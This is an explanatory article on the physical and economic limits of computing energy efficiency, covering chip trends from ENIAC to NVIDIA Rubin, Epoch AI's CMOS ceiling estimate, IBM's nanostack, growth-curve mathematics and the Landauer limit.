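# Can computing efficiency per operation grow without limit, and what would human control of its development change?

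## What efficiency per operation means, and three senses of "without limit"

Computing efficiency is the amount of computing, or of useful results from computing, that a machine delivers for a given amount of some resource, usually energy. It has risen for as long as electronic computers have existed, and artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on that rise because training and running large AI models takes enormous numbers of arithmetic steps. Whether efficiency can grow forever is a question for physics, computer science and economics. It is hard to answer partly because "efficiency" covers several quantities with different limits, and people who call its growth unlimited may mean different things.

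### Bits, operations and joules

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two values written as 0 and 1. Computers store numbers as strings of bits, and longer strings can represent more different numbers. A string of 4 bits allows 16 patterns, 8 bits allow 256, and 16 bits allow 65,536. Engineers call the string's length the number's precision. AI programs mostly use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. Some bits hold the digits and others set the position of the point, so a short string can cover both very large and very small values.

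An operation is one elementary step of a computer, here usually one arithmetic step on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. An operation on floating-point numbers is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The joule is the standard unit of energy, about what it takes to lift an apple one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so Epoch AI's *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* measures efficiency in operations per joule of energy turned into heat, or FLOP/J. (CMOS is the silicon transistor technology used in nearly all of today's processors.) The figures are so large that researchers usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million.

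A figure in FLOP/J means little without the precision of the operations. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that CMOS chips can reach at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly two hundred times the efficiency of chips at the time. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the chips of its day at about 10¹³ FLOP/J and gives no precision. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that silicon's efficiency could still grow 470-fold, which is more than Ho and colleagues found two years earlier, even though chips had improved in between. Rounding explains some of the mismatch, and a difference in the kind of operation counted probably explains some of the rest.

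Designers can also change precision. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured small language models on a range of chips and found that each step down in precision towards 4-bit numbers cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. A manufacturer can therefore raise FLOP/J by using fewer bits per number, but the program may then give worse answers or need more operations to give the same ones.

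### Energy, money and useful results

Operations per joule is a property of hardware, and it is the quantity to which physical limits apply most directly.

Operations per dollar measures how much computation a buyer gets for their money. It depends on energy use and the price of electricity, but also on the price of the chip, how many years it runs and competition among suppliers. If a chipmaker halves its prices, operations per dollar rises even though each operation uses as much energy as before. AI companies can likewise cut the prices they charge customers without using less energy per operation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, attributes the recent fall in those prices partly to price competition and partly to better hardware and algorithms.

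Useful result per operation is a property of software. The result can be a translated page, a correct answer or a finished weather forecast, as long as it stays the same throughout a comparison. Two programs on the same chip can differ greatly on this measure because one reaches the result in fewer operations.

Energy and software combine in a simple identity:

result per joule = (operations per joule) × (result per operation)

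Dividing a chip's operations per joule by a program's operations per task gives tasks per joule, because the operations cancel. Suppose a chip does 10¹² operations per joule and a program needs 10¹³ operations to translate a page. Each page takes 10 joules. If a new chip does 2 × 10¹² operations per joule and a new program needs only 2 × 10¹² operations per page, each page takes 1 joule. Translation is now ten times as efficient, with a factor of 2 from the chip and a factor of 5 from the program.

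The identity also shows how limits on the two factors combine. If chips could improve at most 100-fold and the program at most 1,000-fold, pages per joule could rise at most 100,000-fold. If either factor could grow without limit, and the other did not shrink to offset it, pages per joule could also grow without limit. Anyone who claims a limit on what computers can achieve with a joule therefore has to show that both factors are limited. "Efficiency per operation" can refer to either factor, the energy an operation uses or the work it does.

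Real measurements rarely separate the factors in the identity cleanly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that accuracy per joule (the share of questions a model answers correctly, divided by the average energy per question) rose 18-fold between 2023 and 2025 for models small enough to run on a personal computer. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 5.9 to better hardware. The 3.1 matches the rise in the share of questions that the best such model answered correctly, from 23.2% to 71.3%. The 5.9 therefore seems to include everything else that affected the energy used per answer, such as faster memory and any change in the number of operations a model performs. It is close to the identity's hardware factor, but it doesn't measure operations per joule alone.

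The same study shows why joules and watts are not interchangeable. Accuracy per watt rose only 5.3-fold, because a watt is a rate. A chip that draws the same power and finishes in half the time gains nothing in accuracy per watt and doubles its accuracy per joule. (Operations per second per watt, a common figure on data sheets, is the same thing as operations per joule, since the seconds cancel.)

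None of these ratios measures the total amount of computing in the world. That total can grow without any gain in efficiency, and could keep growing long after efficiency stops improving, if companies build more chips and power stations. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in software efficiency, grows roughly tenfold a year. A factor of about 2.5 of that growth comes from spending more on hardware rather than from greater efficiency. Forethought also treats chip production as having a separate limit, which depends on how much of the sun's energy people could capture.

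### Unbounded, practically unlimited, or infinite by a date

In the strict mathematical sense, efficiency grows without limit if it eventually passes any number one can name. This growth can be slow. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on is unbounded, although each step adds a smaller percentage than the one before. Efficiency could also rise forever and still be bounded, just as the sequence ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on rises at every step but never reaches 1. For operations per joule to be unbounded, the energy used per operation would have to fall towards zero. The Landauer limit, a minimum heat for erasing a bit, rules this out for ordinary computing.

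An efficiency ratio can also look unbounded because it leaves out some of the energy used. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) gives an example. A device starts with a supply of blank memory, all zeros, and copies information into it in reversible steps. If the steps are slow enough, the device gives off arbitrarily little heat, and the number of bits it stores per joule can grow without limit. But preparing blank memory takes energy, and the ratio has a limit once that energy is counted and the device has to reuse its memory. A claim that efficiency has no limit therefore needs to state which uses of energy it counts.

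In a second, looser sense, "without limit" means that a ceiling exists but is too far away to matter. Whether it matters depends on the purpose as well as the machine. In the online discussion of *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, one suggestion is that forecasters should state a trend's expected minimum, maximum and midpoint, ideally with error bars, or else say that the maximum is too distant to be relevant to the practical question at hand. But exponential growth can reach a ceiling sooner than its distance suggests. If efficiency doubled every two years, it would reach a ceiling a thousand times above its current level in about twenty years, and one a million times above it in about forty. A company planning its next data centre could ignore either ceiling, but a forecast for the rest of the century would have to account for both.

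The strongest claim is that efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. Exponential growth never does this, however fast it is, because each doubling takes as long as the last. It can happen if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. For example, efficiency might start at 1 and reach 2 after 8 years, 4 after 12, 8 after 14 and 16 after 15. The waiting times 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … add up to 16, so efficiency doubles infinitely many times before year 16. This growth, E(t) = 1 / (1 − t/16), is called hyperbolic. Its rate is proportional to E², whereas the rate of exponential growth is proportional to E. A rate proportional to any power of E greater than 1 also makes efficiency infinite at a finite date.

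Such formulas come up when a quantity speeds its own growth, as when better AI designs better AI. Genewein and colleagues say that AI improving itself could produce hyperbolic growth, but that in finite natural systems, friction usually slows growth far short of infinity and bends the curve into an S. Forethought likewise judges that, although progress goes to infinity in simplified models of self-improving AI, real progress would level off in software, chip technology and chip production.

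The best-known prediction of infinite growth by a finite date came from population studies. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly 2,000 years of world population estimates and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, recounts that a little over 8 billion people were alive when the day came. The exact date was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the fit had an error of five and a half years either way. Although its end point was impossible, the formula described population growth fairly accurately for decades, until about 1993.

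### Why the record so far cannot settle the matter

We can't simply read the answer off past data. In the table below, the upper series doubles at every step and has no ceiling, while the lower one follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
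| Ceiling of 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 31.0 | 204 | 506 | 970 |

After five doublings, the bounded series and pure doubling differ by 3%, less than the error in most measurements of computer performance. By step 15, pure doubling is more than thirty times as large. Early on, the bounded series lags by a percentage roughly equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached, so with a ceiling of a million, the gap would take fifteen doublings to reach 3%. Steady growth so far is therefore good evidence that a ceiling is not close, but no evidence that there isn't one.

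AI forecasters have had the same argument about the difficulty of the tasks that AI models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long each task takes a human expert, and had found exponential growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and estimated that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. They also conceded that data alone could not rule out either curve. The FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. According to the essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model to appear departed from the fitted S-curve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue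 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update still showed some capabilities growing exponentially.

Ge and colleagues prove that if progress is a product of several S-curves, each taking off later than the one before, the total can keep growing steeply until the last of them bends. A long, smooth record of progress may therefore come from a succession of technologies, each with its own ceiling, and it continues only as long as somebody finds the next one. According to the essay, airspeed records rose this way through several generations of engine until they stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer could have worked out from the engine itself how fast it could go, but someone extrapolating past records could not. Likewise, a ceiling for computing efficiency has to be derived from the physics of the operation and the mathematics of the task.

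### Two questions about human control

Human control here means that people can decide, step by step or by setting rules, which hardware and software gets developed and how fast. The alternative is that AI systems do the research and also decide its direction and pace.

One question is whether the ceiling depends on who controls development. Every ceiling rests on assumptions, such as silicon transistors, room temperature or a given precision. Some assumptions are laws of nature and others are choices a designer could change, so the answer may differ between ceilings.

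The other question is whether control affects the path towards the ceiling, including how fast efficiency rises, which technologies it passes through, and whether it ever gets near the top. Forethought set human constraints aside to estimate physical limits, but noted that regulation, among other things, could slow progress long before those limits came into play. The answers to the two questions may differ. Von Foerster's curve failed well before the planet ran out of room, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs interviewed, said this was because the model had left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children.

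## The record so far and the ceiling of silicon chips

### From ENIAC to AI chips

Computers of the 1940s used about 100 joules per operation. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) traces the decline to millionths of a joule in early personal computers, billionths in the Pentium III and the PlayStation 3, and trillionths in accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency has improved roughly a quadrillion-fold, or fifteen orders of magnitude, since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in 1946.

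In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues found that operations per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years since the start of the computer age. Engineers now call this trend Koomey's law, but it has since slowed. Koomey reanalysed the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. Over ten years, efficiency would grow 76-fold at the old pace and 14-fold at the new one. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) reports a doubling time of 2.29 years for supercomputers between 2008 and 2023. Their speed doubled every 1.85 years over the same period, which implies that the fastest machines also drew about 7% more power each year.

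These figures describe computers running at full load. Koomey points out that most laptops and phones sit idle most of the time, and that their efficiency in typical use rose faster than their peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016. This difference matters less for AI chips, because their owners try to keep them busy.

The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved slightly faster than that of computers in general. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of about two years. At 16-bit precision, the most efficient chips at the time were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J, and NVIDIA's H100, at up to 1.4 × 10¹². The H100, which went on sale in 2022, is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of accelerator. Researchers often use it for comparison. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which has entries up to September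 2026, still gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year.

Operations per dollar have risen faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then a near doubling each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Rahman's earlier estimate, in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024), was much lower.

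Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip gains nothing by doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. But suppliers' profits still affect the performance per dollar. Google's v6e chip delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, partly because Google designs it in-house and doesn't pay NVIDIA's margin.

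### The newest chips at each precision

NVIDIA's Rubin, which reached customers in 2026, is much more efficient at lower precision. Its datasheet lists 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 35 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, and assumes 1,800 watts per chip in its comparisons. Dividing speed by power gives the efficiencies in the table below. All are "dense" figures, which count only operations that the chip performs. Manufacturers also quote "sparse" figures, which can be twice as high because they include multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The 5.65 × 10¹² operations per joule that Katti and colleagues list for the H100 is a sparse 8-bit figure, so the table shows half of it.

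| Precision | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J | 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP/J | 1.6-fold |
| 8 bits | 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP/J | 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J | 3.4-fold |
| 4 bits | no 4-bit arithmetic | 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/J | – |

Growth of 40% a year would have produced a 3.8-fold gain in those four years. Efficiency at 8 bits grew nearly that fast, but at 16 bits it grew only about 12% a year. Moving from 16-bit work on an H100 to 4-bit work on Rubin would give a 14-fold gain, but most of that comes from using shorter numbers.

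Even the 16-bit gain may be overstated. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts the chip's final power rating at 2,300 watts, which would lower its 16-bit efficiency to about 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J if the speed stayed the same. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, notes that Rubin chips are not strictly more efficient than their Blackwell predecessors, because power rose along with speed. In Sharma's account, Rubin's advantage appears in whole racks, where faster memory and links move data more efficiently.

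Whole installations are less efficient than single chips. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 Rubin chips at a maximum of 227 kilowatts, which works out to 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 16 bits, slightly below a single H100. NVIDIA's listed speeds for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips imply 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J. But the site cannot run every chip at full power at once, because the racks would need about 126 megawatts, so NVIDIA's software shares power among them. Sharma assumes 10¹² FLOP/J for real workloads, in which chips spend some of their time waiting for memory and networks.

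Scientific computing needs numbers with more bits and gets far fewer operations per joule. Sharma gives 5.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/J at 64 bits for El Capitan, a US supercomputer.

### Where the gains came from

A transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on or off. To switch it, a circuit must put electric charge on the transistor's control terminal, called the gate, and on the wire leading to it. The amount of charge they hold per volt is their capacitance, C. In ordinary chips, charging and then discharging them turns about CV² of energy into heat, where V is the supply voltage. A chip can therefore save energy by reducing the capacitance, the voltage or the number of times transistors switch per operation.

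Shrinking transistors once reduced both their capacitance and their voltage. If every dimension shrinks by 30%, capacitance also falls by about 30%. If voltage falls by 30% too, the energy per switch drops to 0.7³, or 34% of its earlier value. Robert Dennard of IBM worked out this scaling rule in the 1970s, and for about three decades each generation of chips was smaller, faster and more energy-efficient. Koomey says in MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) that work that improves performance, such as shrinking components and reducing their capacitance, also improves energy efficiency. *CMOS 2.0* (2025) likewise links higher transistor density to more performance per watt.

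Shrinking transistors saved less energy once voltages stopped falling. Without a lower voltage, the same 30% shrink saves only 30% of the energy. Koomey dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2000 and says this is why efficiency has doubled more slowly since.

Chips ran at about 5 volts in the 1980s and run at about 0.7 volts today. Because energy per operation depends on the square of the voltage, that drop alone cut it by a factor of about 50. Voltage can't fall that far again, because at room temperature an ideal silicon transistor needs a change of about 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum, a transistor would carry only four times as much current when on as when off, making the two states hard to distinguish in a large circuit.

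Specialised circuits also saved a large amount of energy. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy on the control circuitry that selects which operation to run next. A GPU shares this circuitry among many arithmetic units, and Google's tensor processing units share it even more widely. These gains will run out once designers have removed all such overhead and only the arithmetic is left.

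Lower precision is the most recent source of efficiency gains and the easiest to exhaust. The simplest multiplication circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the circuit to about a quarter of its size. Going from 64 bits to 4 takes four halvings. Only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, and they would save at most a factor of 16 in multiplication. Programs would also have to work with numbers that can take only four values at 2 bits and two values at 1 bit.

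Shrinking transistors is the one method engineers have been able to repeat many times. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* analysed 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores (units that can each work on a share of a task) explained almost all the growth in their speed. It assumed that shrinking would stop at about 0.7 nanometres, or billionths of a metre, and predicted that GPU speed would level off between 2027 and 2035. The limit would be between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations per second at 32 bits, not counting the special circuits GPUs use for AI. Rubin, at 1.3 × 10¹⁴, is already in that range.

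### How Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the ceiling

Speed is a different matter from energy per operation, and the fullest public estimate of a ceiling on efficiency is the one by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI. They add up the two main uses of energy in a chip:

energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy used in switching transistors, where Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches per operation. The second is the energy used in charging wires, where c is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. The paper assumes that each switch charges one wire, so N appears in both terms. It then considers how low each quantity could go in a chip that sacrifices everything else to efficiency.

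**Energy per switch.** The starting point is the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing a bit must release as heat. A transistor that used so little energy would make constant errors because thermal noise would flip it. Reliable switching takes at least ten times as much energy, and perhaps several hundred times.

**Switches per operation.** An efficient circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a working chip switch at once, which gives a minimum of 30 switches per operation. The upper figure of 3,000 assumes that control and reliability require ten times as much circuitry, and that idle transistors save little. The estimate of overhead was checked against the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can do per clock tick. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about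 ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

**Wires.** Capacitance per metre stayed the same in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Thinner wires slow signals down, and the insulating materials that would lower capacitance tend to be brittle. The paper still allows for a tenfold improvement. It estimates wire length as about five times the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates. That spacing is about 48 nanometres in advanced chips. In the industry roadmap, it falls to 38 nanometres by 2037, and the paper takes 2.5 nanometres as the smallest physically plausible value.

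**Voltage.** They allow 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and reject the theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts as unworkable outside a laboratory.

| Quantity | Today | Range at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ J | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | – | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre (c) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Average wire length (L) | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
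| Voltage (V) | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

For example, with values from the middle of each range, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation (300 switches at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each). The wires use 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, given a length of 49 nanometres, a capacitance of 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ farads per metre and a voltage of 0.245 volts. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J.

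The ranges are so wide that one such sum means little. With every value at its worst or best, the transistor term alone would allow between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J. The wire term spans almost six orders of magnitude. (The paper's table gives 1.3 × 10¹⁸ as the most optimistic figure for wires, but its own ranges multiply out to 1.3 × 10¹⁹, and the text uses about 10¹⁹.) The paper therefore uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from each range and works out the sum. A value between 0.1 and 0.2 volts, for example, is as likely to be picked as one between 0.2 and 0.4. The simulation also lets some quantities vary together, since a design that shortens wires may affect their capacitance or voltage.

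The geometric mean of the simulated results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J at 4 bits. It is lower than the mid-range sum because a bad value for either term can dominate the total. The conversion to 16 bits assumes that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Dividing by 16 therefore gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, which is 207 times the efficiency of an H100. The simulated results spread by about a factor of five in either direction, so Epoch AI puts the room for improvement at 50 to 1,000-fold. This range covers about one standard deviation on each side, or a probability of roughly two in three.

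At 40% growth a year, a 207-fold gain takes about 16 years (ln 207 / ln 1.4) and would be reached in 2038, counting from the H100's release. A 50-fold gain would be reached around 2034 and a 1,000-fold gain around 2043. NVIDIA's chips have improved by 12% a year at 16 bits since the H100, and at that rate the 207-fold gain would take 47 years. Growth would probably slow as chips neared the ceiling, so these dates are the earliest that each rate allows.

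The ceiling also limits operations per dollar. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000, so cheaper manufacturing can still greatly reduce what buyers pay. But even if chips were free, buyers would have to pay for power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 10²² operations at the 16-bit ceiling. An H100 working at full speed for five years delivers about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, roughly 1/2,000 of that limit. If performance per dollar kept growing at 49% a year, it would reach the limit in about 19 years.

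### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission is memory. Ho and colleagues count only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, because they want an upper limit. In their survey of today's chips, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 trillionths of a joule, while reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 trillionths. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses more energy than 500 operations on it. Chips avoid most of that energy use by fetching a number once and using it hundreds of times, but some programs cannot reuse their data so often. Katti and colleagues describe a "memory wall", in which AI models outgrow the memory available on each chip, and regard communication as the main obstacle to further savings.

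A chip's efficiency ceiling can't be applied to a whole data centre, because other equipment also uses power. Epoch AI found that GPUs account for only about 40% of the power that AI data centres use. If GPUs became 200 times as efficient and nothing else in the building improved, the whole site would do only about 1.7 times as much work per joule. This is not a forecast, because much of the other equipment is also electronics that engineers can improve.

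Leakage, the small current that passes through transistors even when they are off, is a smaller concern. With older designs, an H100's 80 billion transistors would have wasted about 520 watts this way. The FinFET design, which wraps the gate around three sides of the channel, has since cut leakage by orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues calculate that at the efficiency ceiling, leakage would use 10 to 100 times less energy than switching and wires, even if transistors leaked as much as they do now.

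That calculation assumes a supply of 0.1 volts, but low voltage is hard to combine with low leakage because a transistor that turns on at a very low voltage tends not to turn off completely. Engineers disagree more directly about the supply voltage than about any other single choice in the model. One cited study found that total energy was lowest at about 0.2 volts, and another argued that practical chips need at least 0.5. At 0.5 volts, the mid-range sum falls from 9 × 10¹⁵ to about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J.

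The conversion to 16 bits could also err in the other direction. The size of a multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, but the energy needed to move a number grows only in proportion to its length. If all the energy per operation grew in proportion to length, the 16-bit ceiling would be about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, or 840 times the H100's efficiency. Real chips fall between these two scaling rules or outside them, depending on which precision their designers favour. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, whereas Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16 but only twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8.

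Finally, the ceiling applies only to a particular kind of chip. Ho and colleagues exclude chips that recover the energy of each switch, compute with light or analogue signals, do arithmetic inside the memory, or use engineered materials such as carbon nanotubes, because the estimate would mean little if it had to cover anything that could be called a chip.

### Rival estimates and the evidence from newer chips

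Katti and colleagues give a much lower ceiling. They write that researchers typically put the energy floor of CMOS at about 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), or 10¹³ FLOP/J. They cite Ho and colleagues as one of two sources, although that paper's typical result is about 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits. Katti and colleagues don't specify the numerical precision of the operations. At 4 bits, Rubin uses about 52 femtojoules per operation, already below their floor. At 16 bits it uses about 450, so the floor would allow only a 4.5-fold gain. Their figure fits the energy used for arithmetic on today's chips better than it fits a physical limit.

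Past estimates of the limit for "current technology" have held up poorly. Ho and colleagues recall that in 2005 the engineer Michael Frank put the limit for technology at the time at around 10¹⁰ FLOP/J at 64 bits. The supercomputer El Capitan achieves nearly six times that. Frank gave no margin of error, and the technology has changed since, so it is hard to say whether his estimate was wrong in 2005 or just no longer applies.

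Epoch AI also cites two forecasts of different quantities. Veedrac (2021) argued that engineers could still pack 20 to 100 times as many transistors into a given area. Cotra (2020) expected the price of computing to level off after falling about a million-fold from 2020. Cotra's figure is larger partly because it includes cheaper manufacturing and more specialised chips as well as better transistors.

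Newer chips are still too far below the ceiling to test it. Assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, Rubin is about 130-fold below the ceiling at 16 bits, 120-fold at 8 and 240-fold at 4. Since 2022, NVIDIA has gained little efficiency at 16 bits and much more by designing for 8 and 4, so it has been using up the one-time gain from lower precision while the repeatable gain from better transistors has slowed.

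### IBM's sub-1-nanometre chip

On 25 June 2026, IBM announced a new transistor design, the "nanostack", which it described as the first chip technology below 1 nanometre (IBM, 2026). Silicon chips pair two types of transistor, which normally sit side by side. IBM puts one above the other, slightly staggered, by building on two bonded layers of silicon. The company says this design fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, about twice as many as the 2-nanometre technology it announced in 2021.

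IBM calls this the 0.7-nanometre generation, but such numbers stopped measuring any part of a chip long ago. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) gives the distance between neighbouring gates as 42 to 45 nanometres, against 45 to 48 in IBM's 2-nanometre design. Most of the extra density comes from stacking. The announcement is therefore not evidence that transistors have reached the 0.7-nanometre limit in Epoch AI's earlier study.

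IBM also describes the energy saving in two ways that don't agree. The press release projects "70 percent greater energy efficiency" than the 2-nanometre technology, which would mean 1.7 times as much work per joule. IBM Research's *What is a nanostack?* promises 70% less energy consumption, which would mean 3.3 times as much. More Than Moore read an IBM graph as showing that a nanostack transistor matches the speed of the fastest 2-nanometre one on 21% of the power, which fits the larger figure better. But that comparison uses the older transistor at its least efficient setting, and it covers only single transistors, not the long wires and memory of a complete chip.

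Both figures are projections. The Next Web's *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology* (2026) reports that a chip could offer either the saving or the promised 50% gain in performance, not both, and that no product exists yet. IBM expects production in five years at the earliest. It still has to find ways to get heat out of the stacked layers, and software companies have to write design tools for circuits with transistors on two levels. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) also reports that the team is still working on heat and on fitting the chips into existing high-performance systems.

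IBM's previous announcement is a reason for caution. In 2021 the company projected that its 2-nanometre chips would use 75% less energy than the most advanced chips of the time, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IBM unveils world's first 2-nanometer chip technology*. Five years later, More Than Moore found that no manufacturer had matched the density IBM reported for them. IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* predicts that 2-nanometre chips will come into wide use only towards the end of the decade. The same post estimates that an AI accelerator with nanostack transistors could do 9,000 trillion operations per second, but it doesn't give the numerical precision. Rubin already does almost twice that at 8 bits, but less than half at 16 bits.

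The nanostack still switches silicon transistors with electric charge and discards the energy afterwards, so the ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated applies to it. It could bring chips closer to that ceiling, mainly by shortening wires. It does little to lower voltage. IBM tested its transistors at 0.65 volts, slightly above the highest value in the model's range. IBM's two announcements were five years apart. Over that time, a 3.3-fold gain works out to 27% a year and a 1.7-fold gain to 11%. Both are below the 40% trend, so designers would have to find the rest in circuits, memory or precision. With better transistors alone, a 200-fold improvement would take between four and five 3.3-fold gains, or about ten 1.7-fold gains. IBM Research expects the nanostack to keep transistor scaling going until 2040.

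## The energy cost of erasing a bit

The efficiency limit for silicon chips depends on what engineers can do with transistors and wires, but a more general limit applies to any machine that erases information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

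### Two states become one

Landauer's argument concerns operations whose output does not determine their input. A logical AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The simplest case is resetting a bit to 0, which gives 0 whatever the bit held before.

A box containing a single gas molecule, with a removable wall down the middle, can serve as a one-bit memory. The molecule represents 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states, so if both sides are equally likely, they contribute k ln 2. After a reset only one state is possible, so the contribution is k ln 1, or zero.

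By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory loses. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

Working through a physical procedure gives the same number. An operator removes the wall, slowly pushes the molecule into the left half with a piston, and puts the wall back. A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V. The total work to halve the volume is therefore kT ln 2, and all of it leaves as heat because the gas stays at the same temperature.

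Checking the molecule's position first, and pushing only if it is on the right to save energy, moves the bit instead of erasing it, because the machine that checks now holds a record of the position. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), the philosopher of science John Norton sets out two conditions that rule out such shortcuts. The same procedure must work for either starting state, and it must leave the surroundings in the same condition either way.

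This point also resolved an old puzzle about the second law. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) recounts how James Clerk Maxwell imagined in 1867 a demon that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, creating a temperature difference that could run an engine, apparently without expending energy. Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that the demon could in principle gather its information without producing heat, but would have to produce heat when it cleared its memory for the next round.

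At 300 K (27 °C), the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. (Epoch AI starts its silicon estimate from 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2. The difference is small beside the estimate's other uncertainties.)

### From erasures to arithmetic

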